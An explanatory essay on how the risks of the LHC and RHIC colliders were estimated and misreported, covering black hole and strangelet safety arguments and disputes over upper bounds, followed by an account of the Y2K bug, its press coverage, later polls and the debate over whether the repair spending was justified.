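In 2008 Wagner and others asked a federal court in Hawaii to delay the LHC, and the *New York Times* put the suit on its front page. *The Daily Show*, a satirical news programme, mocked Wagner's grasp of probability. The court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on whether the machine was safe. According to Scientific American's *Revisiting Doomsday at the LHC*, a German woman also sued, and a court threw out her second attempt in 2012. By then the LHC had been colliding protons for almost three years. Its first start, in September 2008, had ended in an electrical fault that damaged 53 magnet units.

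### Why physicists expected no harm from black holes

CERN's 2008 safety case rested on two papers. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) covered every proposed disaster, and *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) analysed what would happen if black holes did not evaporate. The case consists of several arguments, each of which is needed only if those before it fail.

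The LHC probably can't make black holes at all. Each proton in its beam carries about as much energy as a flying mosquito, which is far too little to make one under Einstein's theory of gravity. Gravity could become strong enough over very short distances only if space has extra dimensions of a suitable kind.

If the LHC did make a black hole, it should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Stephen Hawking calculated in 1974 that black holes give off radiation and so lose mass, and that the smallest lose it fastest. No experiment had detected this radiation by 2008, but quantum mechanics gives a second reason to expect the decay. It implies that an object will break up unless a conservation law prevents it, and no such law would stop a black hole made from two quarks from turning back into quarks.

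In 2004 William Unruh, who had helped to establish Hawking's result, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that it was an open question whether real black holes emit Hawking radiation. Wagner seized on the paper. Unruh told the *New York Times* that the critics had missed the point, since physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, writes that CERN then stopped relying on Hawking radiation. That is too strong, because Ellis and colleagues still relied on it in 2008, but added an argument for the case in which it does not occur.

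This argument starts from cosmic rays, particles from space that strike the Earth with energies up to and far beyond those of the LHC. Ellis and colleagues calculate that more than 3 × 10²² of them with at least the LHC's collision energy have hit the Earth since it formed, which amounts to about a hundred thousand complete LHC research programmes. (The laboratory's public summary, CERN's *Safety of the LHC*, says about a million. The argument works with either number, but the one meant for the public is ten times more reassuring.)

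The physicists knew that the cosmic-ray argument had a gap. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever the collision makes keeps moving at nearly the speed of light. In the LHC, two protons meet head-on and their motions largely cancel, so a black hole might emerge slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. If black holes carry an electric charge, this difference doesn't matter. Charged objects slow down in matter, so the Earth would already have trapped billions of black holes made by cosmic rays, and it has survived. But a fast black hole with no charge would pass straight through the planet, so the Earth's survival would not show that a slow one is harmless.

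Giddings and Mangano closed this gap by looking at white dwarfs, the burnt-out cores of stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast, uncharged black hole. How quickly the black hole would then grow depends on the distance beyond which extra dimensions no longer affect gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would need longer than the planet's natural lifetime to do any damage. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs over a billion years old that astronomers can still see. The two ranges overlap, so the argument covers every possible distance. Wherever they were unsure, Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest plausible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the star. Neutron stars are even denser and provide a further check.

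The LHC could destroy the Earth only if there were extra dimensions of the right kind, Hawking and more general quantum reasoning were wrong, and the black holes lost their charge by a process that normally depends on the same physics as Hawking radiation. The white dwarf calculation would also have to be wrong. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga challenged that calculation in 2008. Giddings and Mangano replied that Plaga's scenario was inconsistent, though Johnson notes that they did not answer every point.

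### Where the figure of 1 in 50 million came from

*Horizon*'s number had nothing to do with black holes or the LHC. It came from work on strangelets at RHIC.

Protons and neutrons are made of up and down quarks. A strangelet would also contain strange quarks, in roughly equal numbers. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the published version of the Brookhaven review by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, lists four conditions for a disaster. Large lumps of strange matter must be stable, very small ones must last at least a while, a collision must be able to make a strangelet, and that strangelet must have a negative charge. A negative strangelet would attract atomic nuclei, absorb them and grow, perhaps until it had turned the Earth into a ball about 100 metres in radius, whereas a positive one would repel nuclei and remain harmless. The reviewers thought each condition unlikely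 and knew of no good reason to expect the last two.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, tried to set an upper limit on the risk without relying on theories of strange matter. The usual cosmic-ray argument has a gap, because a fast strangelet would probably break up before it came to rest. So they considered the rare cases in which two cosmic rays meet nearly head-on in space and could leave a slow strangelet behind. Over billions of years, gas clouds would sweep up these strangelets and collapse into stars, and each contaminated star would eventually turn into strange matter in an explosion like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. They would see noticeably more if the chance of making a dangerous strangelet in one RHIC collision were greater than about 10⁻¹⁹.

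The rest is multiplication. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year for ten years:

10⁻¹⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ × 10 = 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 50 million

The figure of 1 in 60 million is an upper bound, like the "at most 1 in 200" for Mount Orrin. A larger risk would have left visible traces, but the supernova count is consistent with any smaller risk, including zero. Dar and colleagues wrote that they were deliberately overestimating the danger.

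*Horizon*'s producers told Close that they had taken the number from a book by the cosmologist Martin Rees, who had correctly reported it as a risk of "no more than" 1 in 50 million. Almost every part of that claim was different on the programme's website.

| Part | Dar and colleagues | *Horizon* website |
|---|---|---|
| Event | strangelets destroy the Earth | an unspecified catastrophe, in publicity about black holes |
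| Machine | RHIC | "experiments like the LHC" |
| Probability | at most 1 in 50 million | 1 in 50 million |
| Conditions | strangelets last long enough to end up in stars | none mentioned |
| Period | ten years of running | ten years of running |
| Source | three theorists at CERN | "some scientists" |

Viewers who voted in the poll were therefore weighing a probability that no physicist had put forward, for a machine the calculation didn't cover. *Horizon* didn't mention CERN's 2003 safety study, although CERN's press office had given it to the programme's researchers.

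Close's correction gives the Brookhaven committee's limit on the chance of catastrophe as one part in 10¹⁹. That figure is doubtful because it is far stronger than any limit the committee set for ten years of running the collider. It matches the limit that Dar and colleagues set for a single collision, so Close may have mixed up the two papers.

### Physicists who misread their own limits

Physicists as well as journalists confused a bound with an estimate. Dar and colleagues concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but their limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year allows up to one expected disaster over that time. As the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent pointed out, the calculation is compatible with a high probability that RHIC would destroy the Earth during that period (Kent 2003, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*).

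The first version of the Brookhaven review had the same fault. It described the limit from Dar and colleagues as 100 million times lower than was needed for safety, although a limit 100 million times weaker would have been consistent with RHIC destroying the Earth within about five years. The reviewers also derived their own limits from the survival of the Moon, which cosmic rays have bombarded for billions of years. Under their more cautious assumptions, these limits were about 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 10,000, and the reviewers wrote that both left "a comfortable margin of error".

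Kent later guessed how four eminent physicists could have written that. If RHIC were almost certain to make a killer strangelet in ten years, then on the most cautious assumptions cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 of them on the Moon. The chance that the Moon would have escaped them all is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster at RHIC, but it is hardly any evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000. At that level of risk, the expected number of strangelets on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would have had a chance of e⁻¹, or 37%, of surviving.

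After Kent complained, the reviewers removed the reassuring phrases and wrote that they were not trying to decide what level of risk was acceptable. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, noted that they had changed their position considerably. The reviewers also improved their limits tenfold, making the weakest 1 in 100,000. But in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version. Johnson found that the press, which had covered the scare, did not return to the story when the errors came to light.

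*Horizon* exaggerated the risk by presenting the upper limit as the chance of disaster, while the physicists played it down by treating a limit that sounded small as proof of safety. The second distortion began with the scientists, as does much of the exaggeration in university press releases.

### Kent's 120 deaths

Kent's main objection was that 1 in 50 million isn't small when everyone's life is at stake. The world's population was then about 6 billion, and

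2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120

The limit from Dar and colleagues therefore allows up to 120 expected deaths, an average over a 1 in 50 million chance that everyone dies and the remaining chance that nobody does. By the same calculation, the weakest of Brookhaven's revised limits allows up to 60,000. Kent asks readers to imagine that RHIC were certain to kill exactly 120 people, perhaps through a radiation leak, in which case no government would have approved it. Standard risk analysis treats a small chance of a huge loss as at least as bad as a certain loss equal to the average, which is why people buy insurance. A limit of 1 in 50 million therefore isn't enough by itself to justify the experiment.

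De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. Kent did this to test whether the limit could reassure people without help from theory, as De Rújula and his coauthors had said it could, and Kent is right that it couldn't. He didn't conclude that RHIC would kill 120 people on average, which would be absurd because it repeats *Horizon*'s mistake of treating an upper limit as an estimate. His paper says the risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct.

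A better defence is to compare the limit with risks people already face. Asteroids large enough to threaten human extinction hit the Earth with a probability of roughly 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ per year, and some people at CERN and Brookhaven suggested that a smaller artificial risk would be acceptable. Kent replies that an unavoidable danger doesn't excuse an avoidable one. Nobody would forgive an industry for killing 10,000 bystanders a year because far more people die of natural causes. Kent instead compares colliders with British rules on nuclear waste, which cap the yearly risk of serious harm to a handful of people at about one in a million. Scaling that up to the whole population gives a tolerable yearly risk of extinction of about 10⁻¹⁵, far below any limit based on supernovae or the Moon.

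In their revised review, Jaffe and colleagues didn't consider these limits central to the case for safety, which rested on the physical reasons for thinking that a dangerous strangelet can't exist or can't form at RHIC. Kent deliberately left those reasons aside. The revised review and Kent's paper are therefore compatible, and much of the dispute is about what the physicists had first told the public and the US government.

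Kent's published paper also contained a slip, giving Brookhaven's weakest original limit as 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Johnson copied the number into *The Black Hole Case*, then queried it, and Kent corrected it in 2015, as Johnson recounts in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). The error didn't affect the argument, but it had stood in the literature for over a decade.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

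Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, built a general objection on mistakes like these. When a paper puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if the paper's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the paper puts the risk of catastrophe at about one in a billion and has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. Suppose also that even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000. Multiplying those two chances gives a risk of one in a million from a possible mistake. That is about a thousand times the published figure, so it makes up nearly all of the total risk.

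Both invented numbers can be disputed, but Ord and colleagues have evidence that the first is not exaggerated. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. The paper by Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the paper would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one. The RHIC review also had a real flaw that went unnoticed for five years. It treated the survival of the Earth and Moon as straightforward evidence of safety, although anyone alive to look would see a safe record however high the risk was. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom avoided this problem in 2005 and put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year.

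The chance of disaster if the safety argument fails is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With a population of 6.5 billion, the probability of disaster must stay below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They think it would be too bold to assume this without further argument.

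The layers of the LHC case provide part of that argument. If a single layer fails, for example through an error in the white dwarf calculation, the disaster still requires extra dimensions and a failure of quantum mechanics, so its probability should be far below 0.15%. If "flawed" means that every layer fails together, 1 in 10,000 is probably much too high. Either way, the product is smaller than in the illustration. Ord and colleagues accept part of this and praise Giddings and Mangano for using several arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it fails. The reply is weaker if the layers share a hidden assumption, as the Brookhaven physicists' calculations did.

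The physicists Jaffe and colleagues had made a similar point years earlier. They wrote that no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor assumptions about physics, and that the assumptions needed to defeat the cosmic-ray limits wouldn't make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. In terms of the formula, if the safety argument is flawed, the danger is about as improbable as it was before anyone made the argument. This point is strong when physicists have independent reasons to think the danger improbable, as they do here. But it doesn't justify a figure like one in a billion, because nobody's general sense of what is plausible is that precise.

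The formula's inventors say it also applies to their own argument. Even if there were a 90% chance that their method is wrong and readers should take published figures at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate in their example would still rise to about one in ten million.

### What happened to the physicists' credibility

Physicists who wrote about the scare tended to assume that it did harm. In Project Syndicate's *Apocalypse Not Now*, the physicist Tony Rothman complained that doomsday panics were becoming more damaging, that scientists had lost valuable time refuting the black hole claims, and that lawsuits over the LHC had cost millions of dollars. Rothman gives no source for the cost, and neither lost time nor legal fees show that scientists lost the public's trust. The essay blames the false alarm on "prophets of doom" and the journalists who gave them a platform. Physicists had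 denied the danger all along, so they were not blamed when it failed to appear.

Rothman also had a personal grievance. In 2008 another physicist claimed to have proved that black holes radiate away only about half their mass. Rothman wrote that, if this was correct, black holes made at CERN might last long enough "to be taken seriously", meaning as objects of study. Readers thought he was warning that the black holes could threaten the Earth, and an argument broke out online about whether the two physicists were properly qualified. In this case, the misreading led people to question a scientist's credibility, though nobody recorded how many or for how long.

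Close rejected the view that all publicity is good publicity. The black hole story had already spread to the *New Yorker*, and Close feared that a public misled by such stories would one day influence decisions about the next large accelerator. Kent worried more about the reassurances, arguing that if a safety review looks like public relations for a decision already made, all scientists lose credibility on questions of risk in the long run. Rothman, Close and Kent disagree about who did the damage, but none cites a measurement of trust before and after the coverage.

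Johnson's more specific criticism concerns who reviewed the risk. Four of the five people who wrote CERN's 2008 safety review belonged to its theory division. Outsiders would have been hard to find, since by CERN's account half the world's particle physicists come there for their research. Particle physicists also had reason to fear for their field. The US Congress had cancelled a larger collider in Texas in 1993 after spending $2 billion on it, and Mangano told a conference in 2008 that most of CERN's member governments were waiting for a chance to close the laboratory. The physicist Francesco Calogero, who took RHIC's risks seriously, wrote in 2000 that most of his colleagues seemed to care more about the public relations effect of their words than about complete objectivity.

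Johnson also sees a pattern in which physicists offered one safety argument with complete confidence, dropped it when someone found a weakness, and offered the next just as confidently. In 2010 John Ellis, the first author of CERN's 2008 review, told *Physics World* that such reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion". He explained that the same cosmic-ray evidence counters every new speculation, though a suspicious reader could take his remark as a confession. He added that the community was entitled to see CERN demonstrate its safety.

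This pattern is weaker evidence of bias than Johnson suggests, because unbiased reviewers would also have needed a new argument when theorists changed their minds about black holes. Kapusta also defends the Brookhaven committee, arguing that physicists enjoy proving one another's calculations wrong. It is harder to excuse Brookhaven for leaving the phrases on its website uncorrected.

Calogero proposed setting up two teams, one to assess the danger objectively and the other to try its hardest to prove the experiment dangerous. The American judge Richard Posner wanted a federal board with the power to forbid risky research. Courts were poorly placed to assess the danger or to regulate the research. CERN has legal immunity in Switzerland and France, nearly every qualified witness had a stake in the outcome, and by 2009 no lawsuit had reached a ruling on the merits. The people who sued were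 told that they had brought their case to the wrong forum, and never received an independent assessment of the risk.

Even if the risk had equaled Brookhaven's weakest revised limit, 1 in 100,000 over ten years, a decade without disaster was 99.999% likely, so the quiet decade is little evidence that the risk was lower. Some writers treat the uneventful years as settling whether the collider was safe. The *Scientific American* post, for example, points out that RHIC has been running since 2000 and the world hasn't ended. That may have persuaded people who had expected a disaster within months.

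CERN's funding allows a crude before-and-after comparison. According to Johnson's two accounts, its budget was about 911 million Swiss francs in 2008 and 1.1 billion in 2014, so its member governments evidently didn't abandon it. But they had committed to the LHC long before *Horizon* was broadcast, physicists used it to find the Higgs boson in 2012, and governments can keep funding a laboratory that their voters distrust.

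## Y2K: telling an averted disaster from a false alarm

Ten years without a collider disaster are weak evidence of safety, because those years would probably have passed without one even if the risk were real. The uneventful night of 31 December 1999 is hard to interpret for a different reason. Organisations around the world had spent years, and perhaps $200 billion or more, removing the danger, so we can't tell from the absence of a disaster alone whether that danger was large or small.

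### The two-digit fault

In the 1960s computer storage was expensive, so programmers left out the century and stored 1965 as 65. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017) quotes Alan Greenspan, then head of the US Federal Reserve, admitting to Congress that he had written such programs himself and had never imagined they would last more than a few years.

Suppose a pension program works out the age of someone born in 1965 by subtracting the year of birth from the current year:

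In 1999: 99 − 65 = 34

In 2000: 00 − 65 = −65

In 2000, a program that stored years as two digits would calculate the age of someone born in 1965 as 00 − 65 = −65 instead of 35. The program might then stop, reject the record, or drop the minus sign and start paying a pension. Date comparisons fail in the same way, so a credit card that expires in "00" appears to have expired in 1900. Some errors appeared before 2000. In 1992 Mary Bandar of Winona, aged 104, received an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds, because subtracting her two-digit birth year from the current one gave 92 − 88 = 4.

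Thomas, a software engineer who led the consultancy Deloitte's international Y2K work, describes several related faults. The clocks in many personal computers jumped back to 1 April 1980. Some programmers also failed to treat 2000 as a leap year, because they knew that years divisible by 100 are normally not leap years but didn't know that those divisible by 400 are.

The repair was simple in principle. Programmers could store all four digits of the year, or have the software interpret 00 to 50 as the 2000s and 51 to 99 as the 1900s, which postponed the problem by half a century. The hard part was finding every date in millions of lines of code, much of it undocumented, by a fixed deadline.

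### From a trade magazine to the end of the world

The computer scientist Robert Bemer tried to warn people about the problem in 1971. In 1977 Peter de Jager, a young Canadian computer operator newly hired at IBM, told a manager that a banking system would not work in 2000. According to Time's *The History And The Hype*, the manager laughed. De Jager's first article on the problem, in March 1993, drew little attention. His second, which the trade magazine *Computerworld* published that September as "Doomsday 2000", made him the best-known voice on the subject.

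De Jager told IT World Canada that the headline was not his, and that the article was "rather boring" and described a problem to be fixed. That description is only partly right. The article did forecast a repair bill of billions of dollars, which was if anything too low. But it opened by comparing the computing profession to a driver who can't avoid an imminent crash, and it said programmers had delivered a catastrophe. It also predicted a "credibility crisis" for the profession. De Jager expected people to blame programmers for creating the fault, but he later met people who blamed him for warning about it.

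De Jager (1997), in *You've got to be Kidding!*, makes his claim conditional, beginning with the words "Unless they are fixed". He then imagines every computer program in the world stopping work, with no air traffic, no traffic lights and no deliveries to shops. This is an exaggeration, since many programs never handle dates. Some of the amplification therefore began with the expert, as it often does in university press releases.

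Journalists also exaggerated the experts' warnings. De Jager says he never met a consultant who talked about planes falling out of the sky. In 1995 he would have refused to fly on New Year's Eve 1999, but only because faults in fuel supply and ground support might cause delays. By 1999 he thought most of these problems were fixed, and he flew. Experts had warned that some lifts might respond as if there were a fire and go to the ground floor, but journalists reported that lifts would plunge. De Jager also says that in 1999 the BBC offered to send a crew to interview him at Heathrow only if he was going to say that things were wrong. This account lacks the BBC's side, and de Jager had reason to blame the press.

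The most extreme forecasters dropped the condition from the warning that systems would fail unless they were fixed. The Christian fundamentalist Gary North ran a website that collected scenarios of collapse. Quiggin (2005) wrote in *The Y2K scare* that much of the apocalyptic writing on Y2K presented the bug as a scourge that would sweep modern society away and make room for a simpler one. LA Weekly linked North's position to his religious views but warned readers that he was neither the only doomsayer nor a typical one. John Koskinen, President Clinton's Y2K coordinator, told the Office of International Information Programs in *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that many doomsayers were programmers. They knew that large software projects usually run late, and their conclusion that nobody could finish this one in time, which led them to predict failure outright, was reasonable, though wrong.

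Official forecasts grew calmer as the repairs advanced. In February 1999 a US Senate committee reported that many organisations critical to Americans' safety were "still not fully engaged" in finding a solution (quoted in Balkam, 1999). By November, Koskinen told Congress that power, telephone, financial and transport networks would make the change successfully, though "not every system will be fixed" (Office of International Information Programs, *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations*, 1999). The president expected "no major national breakdowns" (CBS News, *Clinton Y2K Concerns*). Someone who remembered only the February warning would think the authorities had been badly wrong, although their last forecast was close to what happened.

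### What newspapers printed in 1999

Ford, Steward and Bacus (2003) expected to find plenty of doomsday stories in press coverage of Y2K, but they didn't. Their study, *Millennium Madness! Y2K?*, is the best test of whether the press was as hysterical as people often remember. They searched seven American publications through 1999 for articles containing words such as "Y2K", "millennium", "cult" and "Armageddon". The publications were the *New York Times*, the *Chicago Tribune*, the *Los Angeles Times*, two Oklahoma newspapers, *Newsweek* and *U.S. News and World Report*.

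The five newspapers carried 974 such articles. Ford and colleagues classed 610 of them as Y2K articles and only 41, about 4%, as articles about religious movements, cults or the apocalypse. Most of the Y2K articles dealt with how well local, state and federal bodies had prepared. Coverage rose a little in March and April, dropped below its January level from June to October, and peaked in December, though the researchers had also expected it to build through the year.

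The 4% figure probably understates how much of the coverage was frightening. The researchers sorted articles mainly by keywords in their titles, so a story predicting months without electricity would count as "Y2K" and not as "apocalyptic" if its headline used the term "Y2K". Another 110 articles fell into several categories. If all 110 had an apocalyptic theme, which is unlikely, the total would be 151 articles, or 16%. Three people coded the articles, at first by different rules, and they reported no measure of how often they agreed.

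The sample also left out television, where de Jager thought the distortion was worst, and magazines such as *Vanity Fair*. Cleveland Scene quotes that magazine's article "The Y2K Nightmare", in which Robert Sam Anson imagined computers "issuing lunatic commands" in a scenario that ended in riots. *Public response to Y2K* (2003), a chapter in a book on the social amplification of risk, describes newspaper predictions that ranged from a day or two of trouble at the bank to failures of electricity and food distribution. Finally, the study began in January 1999, when public concern had already reached the highest level that Gallup recorded over the following year, so any frightening stories that caused it ran in 1998 or earlier.

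The study is still good evidence that leading American newspapers did not routinely predict catastrophe in 1999. Other coverage was also restrained. *The year 2000 bomb*, in the British magazine Prospect, quoted a manager at the telephone company BT who placed the truth "somewhere between Doomsday and 'it's all a con.'"

The tone of coverage changed within hours of the date passing. On 1 January, the *Daily Oklahoman* printed the headlines "Y2K: Apocalypse Not" and "Y2K Bug turns out to be more like Y2-zzzzz". Its next issue devoted several pages to how each Oklahoma county had prepared, so readers could also learn why the disaster had not happened.

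### How opinion turned against the warnings

Gallup (*Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate*), CBS News (*Poll: Americans OK With Y2K*) and YouGov each asked Americans, in different words, whether the danger had justified the response.

| Date | Sample | Choice offered | Took the danger seriously | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 December 1999 (Gallup) | 622 adults, by telephone | News warnings were "necessary precautions" or "unnecessary overreactions" | 59% | 38% |
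| 2 January 2000 (CBS News) | 707 adults, by telephone | There were few problems because of the time and effort spent fixing them, or because the problems were not serious to begin with | 63% | 32% |
| 11–28 January 2024 (YouGov) | people aged 30 and over, from an online sample of 1,000 adult citizens | "a serious problem which was effectively managed" or "an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources" | 14% | 68% |

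The first two polls have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so the rise from 59% to 63% may be chance. Two days into the new year, Americans credited the repairs by about two to one, so opinion didn't turn against the warnings as soon as the date passed.

The same CBS poll asked why there had been no terrorist attacks over the New Year weekend, and 59% credited the government's precautions while 32% thought the threats had not been serious. These figures are almost the same as those for Y2K, and few respondents can have known much about either threat. The 63% figure for Y2K may therefore reflect a general habit of crediting precautions more than a judgement about software.

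By 2024 the balance had reversed, but the 2000 and 2024 questions aren't equivalent. Someone could have believed all along that the fault needed repair but the warnings were inflated. In 2000 this person would have credited the repairs, since the only alternative was that the problems weren't serious. In 2024 the same person could easily have chosen "exaggerated". YouGov's wording also ties exaggeration to waste, so people who accept only one of the two have to choose an answer that doesn't fit. And 18% said they were unsure.

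Two polls from December 1999 show how much wording can matter. When Gallup asked how likely major problems were in the United States "as a direct or indirect result" of the bug, 37% said very or somewhat likely. In an Associated Press survey that month, which YouGov cites, only 5% expected major problems.

The respondents also differed. Anyone under about 42 in January 2024 was a child when the date changed. In the CBS poll, roughly one person in four reported having stored food or water, while only 7% of YouGov's respondents remembered their family stockpiling supplies. Some of the YouGov respondents had been too young to notice, and others had presumably forgotten.

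A fall from 63% to 14% is probably too large for wording and age alone to explain, so some people must have changed their minds or grown up hearing that Y2K was a joke. The second and third polls were 24 years apart, and nobody can tell from the polls when this happened or whether press coverage caused it.

In 2024, 32% of respondents said they had been very or somewhat concerned about Y2K, but 72% remembered most other people being concerned. That memory fits the end of 1998, when Gallup found 56% very or somewhat concerned. A Time/CNN poll from around the same time, which the historian Zachary Loeb cites in Newsday, put the figure at 59%. The memory doesn't fit December 1999, when Gallup's figure had fallen to 29%.

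### Whether most of the money was wasted

John Quiggin, an Australian economist, doubted the danger in newspaper columns before the date and later made the most careful case against the repair programme. Quiggin doesn't call the bug a hoax, and thinks that the programme prevented some minor problems and that a few systems that must run continuously deserved vigorous repair. Everything else, in Quiggin's view, could have waited until it broke, a policy known as "fix on failure". Australia instead spent an estimated A$12 billion, and its government's final account of the programme was a self-congratulatory 17-page report with no cost-benefit analysis.

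The main evidence comes from places that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Italy repaired only critical systems, and most specialists thought even those repairs were inadequate. Much of Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around 1 January 2000. Yet the power stayed on in Italy, and unprepared small businesses and schools elsewhere reopened in January with few problems.

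Defenders of the repairs first answered that such countries depended less on computers. Koskinen pointed out that many developing countries ran their power and telephone systems on analogue equipment that contained no dates. That may be true of poor countries, but Quiggin rightly calls the argument absurd for Italy. He adds that countries with older machines should have suffered more, because old code was the main cause of the problem.

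The stronger reply is that Italy and other late starters did make repairs, but cheaply, because others had gone first. Engineers tested lifts for about a year before establishing that they were generally safe, and nobody else then needed to repeat the work. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations and the World Bank helped to set up, reported that repairs to business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996 and a few cents by the end, because automated tools had improved. Loeb and a writer in The Conversation similarly argue that the unprepared benefited from software patches others had developed.

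The Center's figures support this reply less well than it supposed. It calculated how much 50 countries had spent relative to their number of automated systems, and the results ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. The Center presented this as evidence that the real differences were smaller than they appeared, but a ratio of 159 to 1 is still very large. A fall in the price per line from $1.50 to 3 cents would account for a factor of 50. The rest must come from something else, such as less thorough work, hidden costs or waste in the countries that spent most.

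Quiggin's reply to the argument about shared knowledge is that if waiting was so cheap, Australia should have waited too. That is hard to dispute for a small firm, but a bank could not have waited, because large systems took too long to repair. US federal agencies began coordinated work in 1995 and were still working in mid-1999. If everyone had waited, there would also have been no tools or test results to borrow.

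### The faults that testers found and the failures that happened

Tests provide some direct evidence of what would have failed without repairs. In 1997 Chrysler shut down an assembly plant and set its clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system locked, so nobody could get in or out, and the time clocks could not have supported the payroll. According to Koskinen, Los Angeles County estimated that about 60% of its computer systems would have stopped, leaving it unable to pay its staff or people on benefits.

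Other tests found far less. The food company Kraft examined 832 of the small computers that control factory machinery. About 83 used dates, and 4% of those, or three, had a fault. Kraft still considered the faults serious, because it would have to stop any production line whose cooking temperatures it couldn't trust. But fears about "embedded" chips inside machinery were mostly wrong. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, records that in late 1998 and early 1999 forecasters expected 2% to 3% of such chips to fail. In the last months of 1999, after more testing, they expected 0.001% to fail, a rate at least 2,000 times lower. Many of the most frightening scenarios, including power station failures, depended on these chips failing. The International Y2K Cooperation Center conceded that a "failure" in such equipment often meant only that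 a machine kept working but reported the wrong information.

Quiggin also argued that earlier awkward dates, such as leap years, had passed without serious trouble, but at least one had not. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year, the software at an aluminium plant subtracted 366 from 366 and got zero, a number it couldn't handle. The plant shut down at once, which damaged equipment and delayed production. Operators at a sister plant in Tasmania, which ran the same software, heard about the fault in time and overrode the software by hand. Thomas repeats this story from the International Y2K Cooperation Center. The incident shows how expensive fix on failure could be for a factory, and how much a single shared warning could save.

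In a related argument, Quiggin cites a forecast by the consultants Gartner that 35% of Y2K failures would occur during 1999. Since nobody had reported a critical failure that year, Quiggin reasons, the best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs. But organisations had already been repairing their systems for several years, so the lack of reported critical failures in 1999 can't show what would have happened without those repairs. It does suggest that by mid-1999 the remaining danger was small.

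The belief that nothing happened on the day is simply wrong. The Senate Special Committee collected hundreds of reported faults, including these:

| Place | Reported failure |
|---|---|
| United States | a military satellite intelligence system failed at its ground station |
| United States | $50 million in Medicare payments arrived a day late |
| Delaware | 800 slot machines shut down |
| Italy | court computers failed in Naples and Venice, and a system in Bari erased its data for 1999 |
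| France | over 15% of small businesses had faults in finance, personnel or production systems |
| Kazakhstan | lift and air-conditioning controls failed in government buildings that lacked an upgrade |
| Sweden | hospitals had trouble with kidney dialysis equipment |

The committee could not verify every incident or be sure the date fault had caused it. It also missed some, because organisations had no reason to publicise their failures. Australia, Britain, Germany and 29 other countries officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had found some there. In Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, the committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, said many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems.

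These failures show that the bug was real, but they also support Quiggin's argument. Italy carried on after its courts lost data. In surveys before 2000, over 70% of American companies said they had already had Y2K faults, and the public had noticed almost none of them. Supporters of the repairs took this as proof that the fault was everywhere, while Quiggin took it as proof that businesses could fix things as they broke. Both readings are right. Some repairs also caused failures. A Florida county's Y2K fixes delayed 20,000 customers' utility bills by a month, and new software put so many errors into Milwaukee's telephone directory that the company agreed to reprint part of it.

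### Why expert testimony doesn't settle the matter

The Senate Special Committee judged that the spending was justified, and Koskinen said that nobody who had worked on the problem thought otherwise. He argued in *20 Years Later, the Y2K Bug Seems Like a Joke* (Uenuma, 2019) that companies don't spend $100 billion on a problem they think isn't serious.

Quiggin explains why they might by looking at managers' incentives. A manager who argued for waiting would gain little if all went well, but would take the blame if anything broke, and in English-speaking countries might face a lawsuit. A manager who repaired everything ran almost no risk, because a quiet January would look like success. Koskinen unintentionally illustrated this when he told the Office of International Information Programs that no manager whose systems had failed could have answered, "Look how much money I saved by not fixing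 it right." His point is a good reason to repair a bank's systems, but it doesn't show how much repair was needed.

Thomas, who earned a living from Y2K work, admits that suppliers took advantage. Some refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so customers had to replace it. Some of the spending was not really on Y2K. Koskinen estimated that in 20% to 25% of cases federal agencies replaced old or inefficient systems outright, and many companies brought forward purchases they would have made within a few years.

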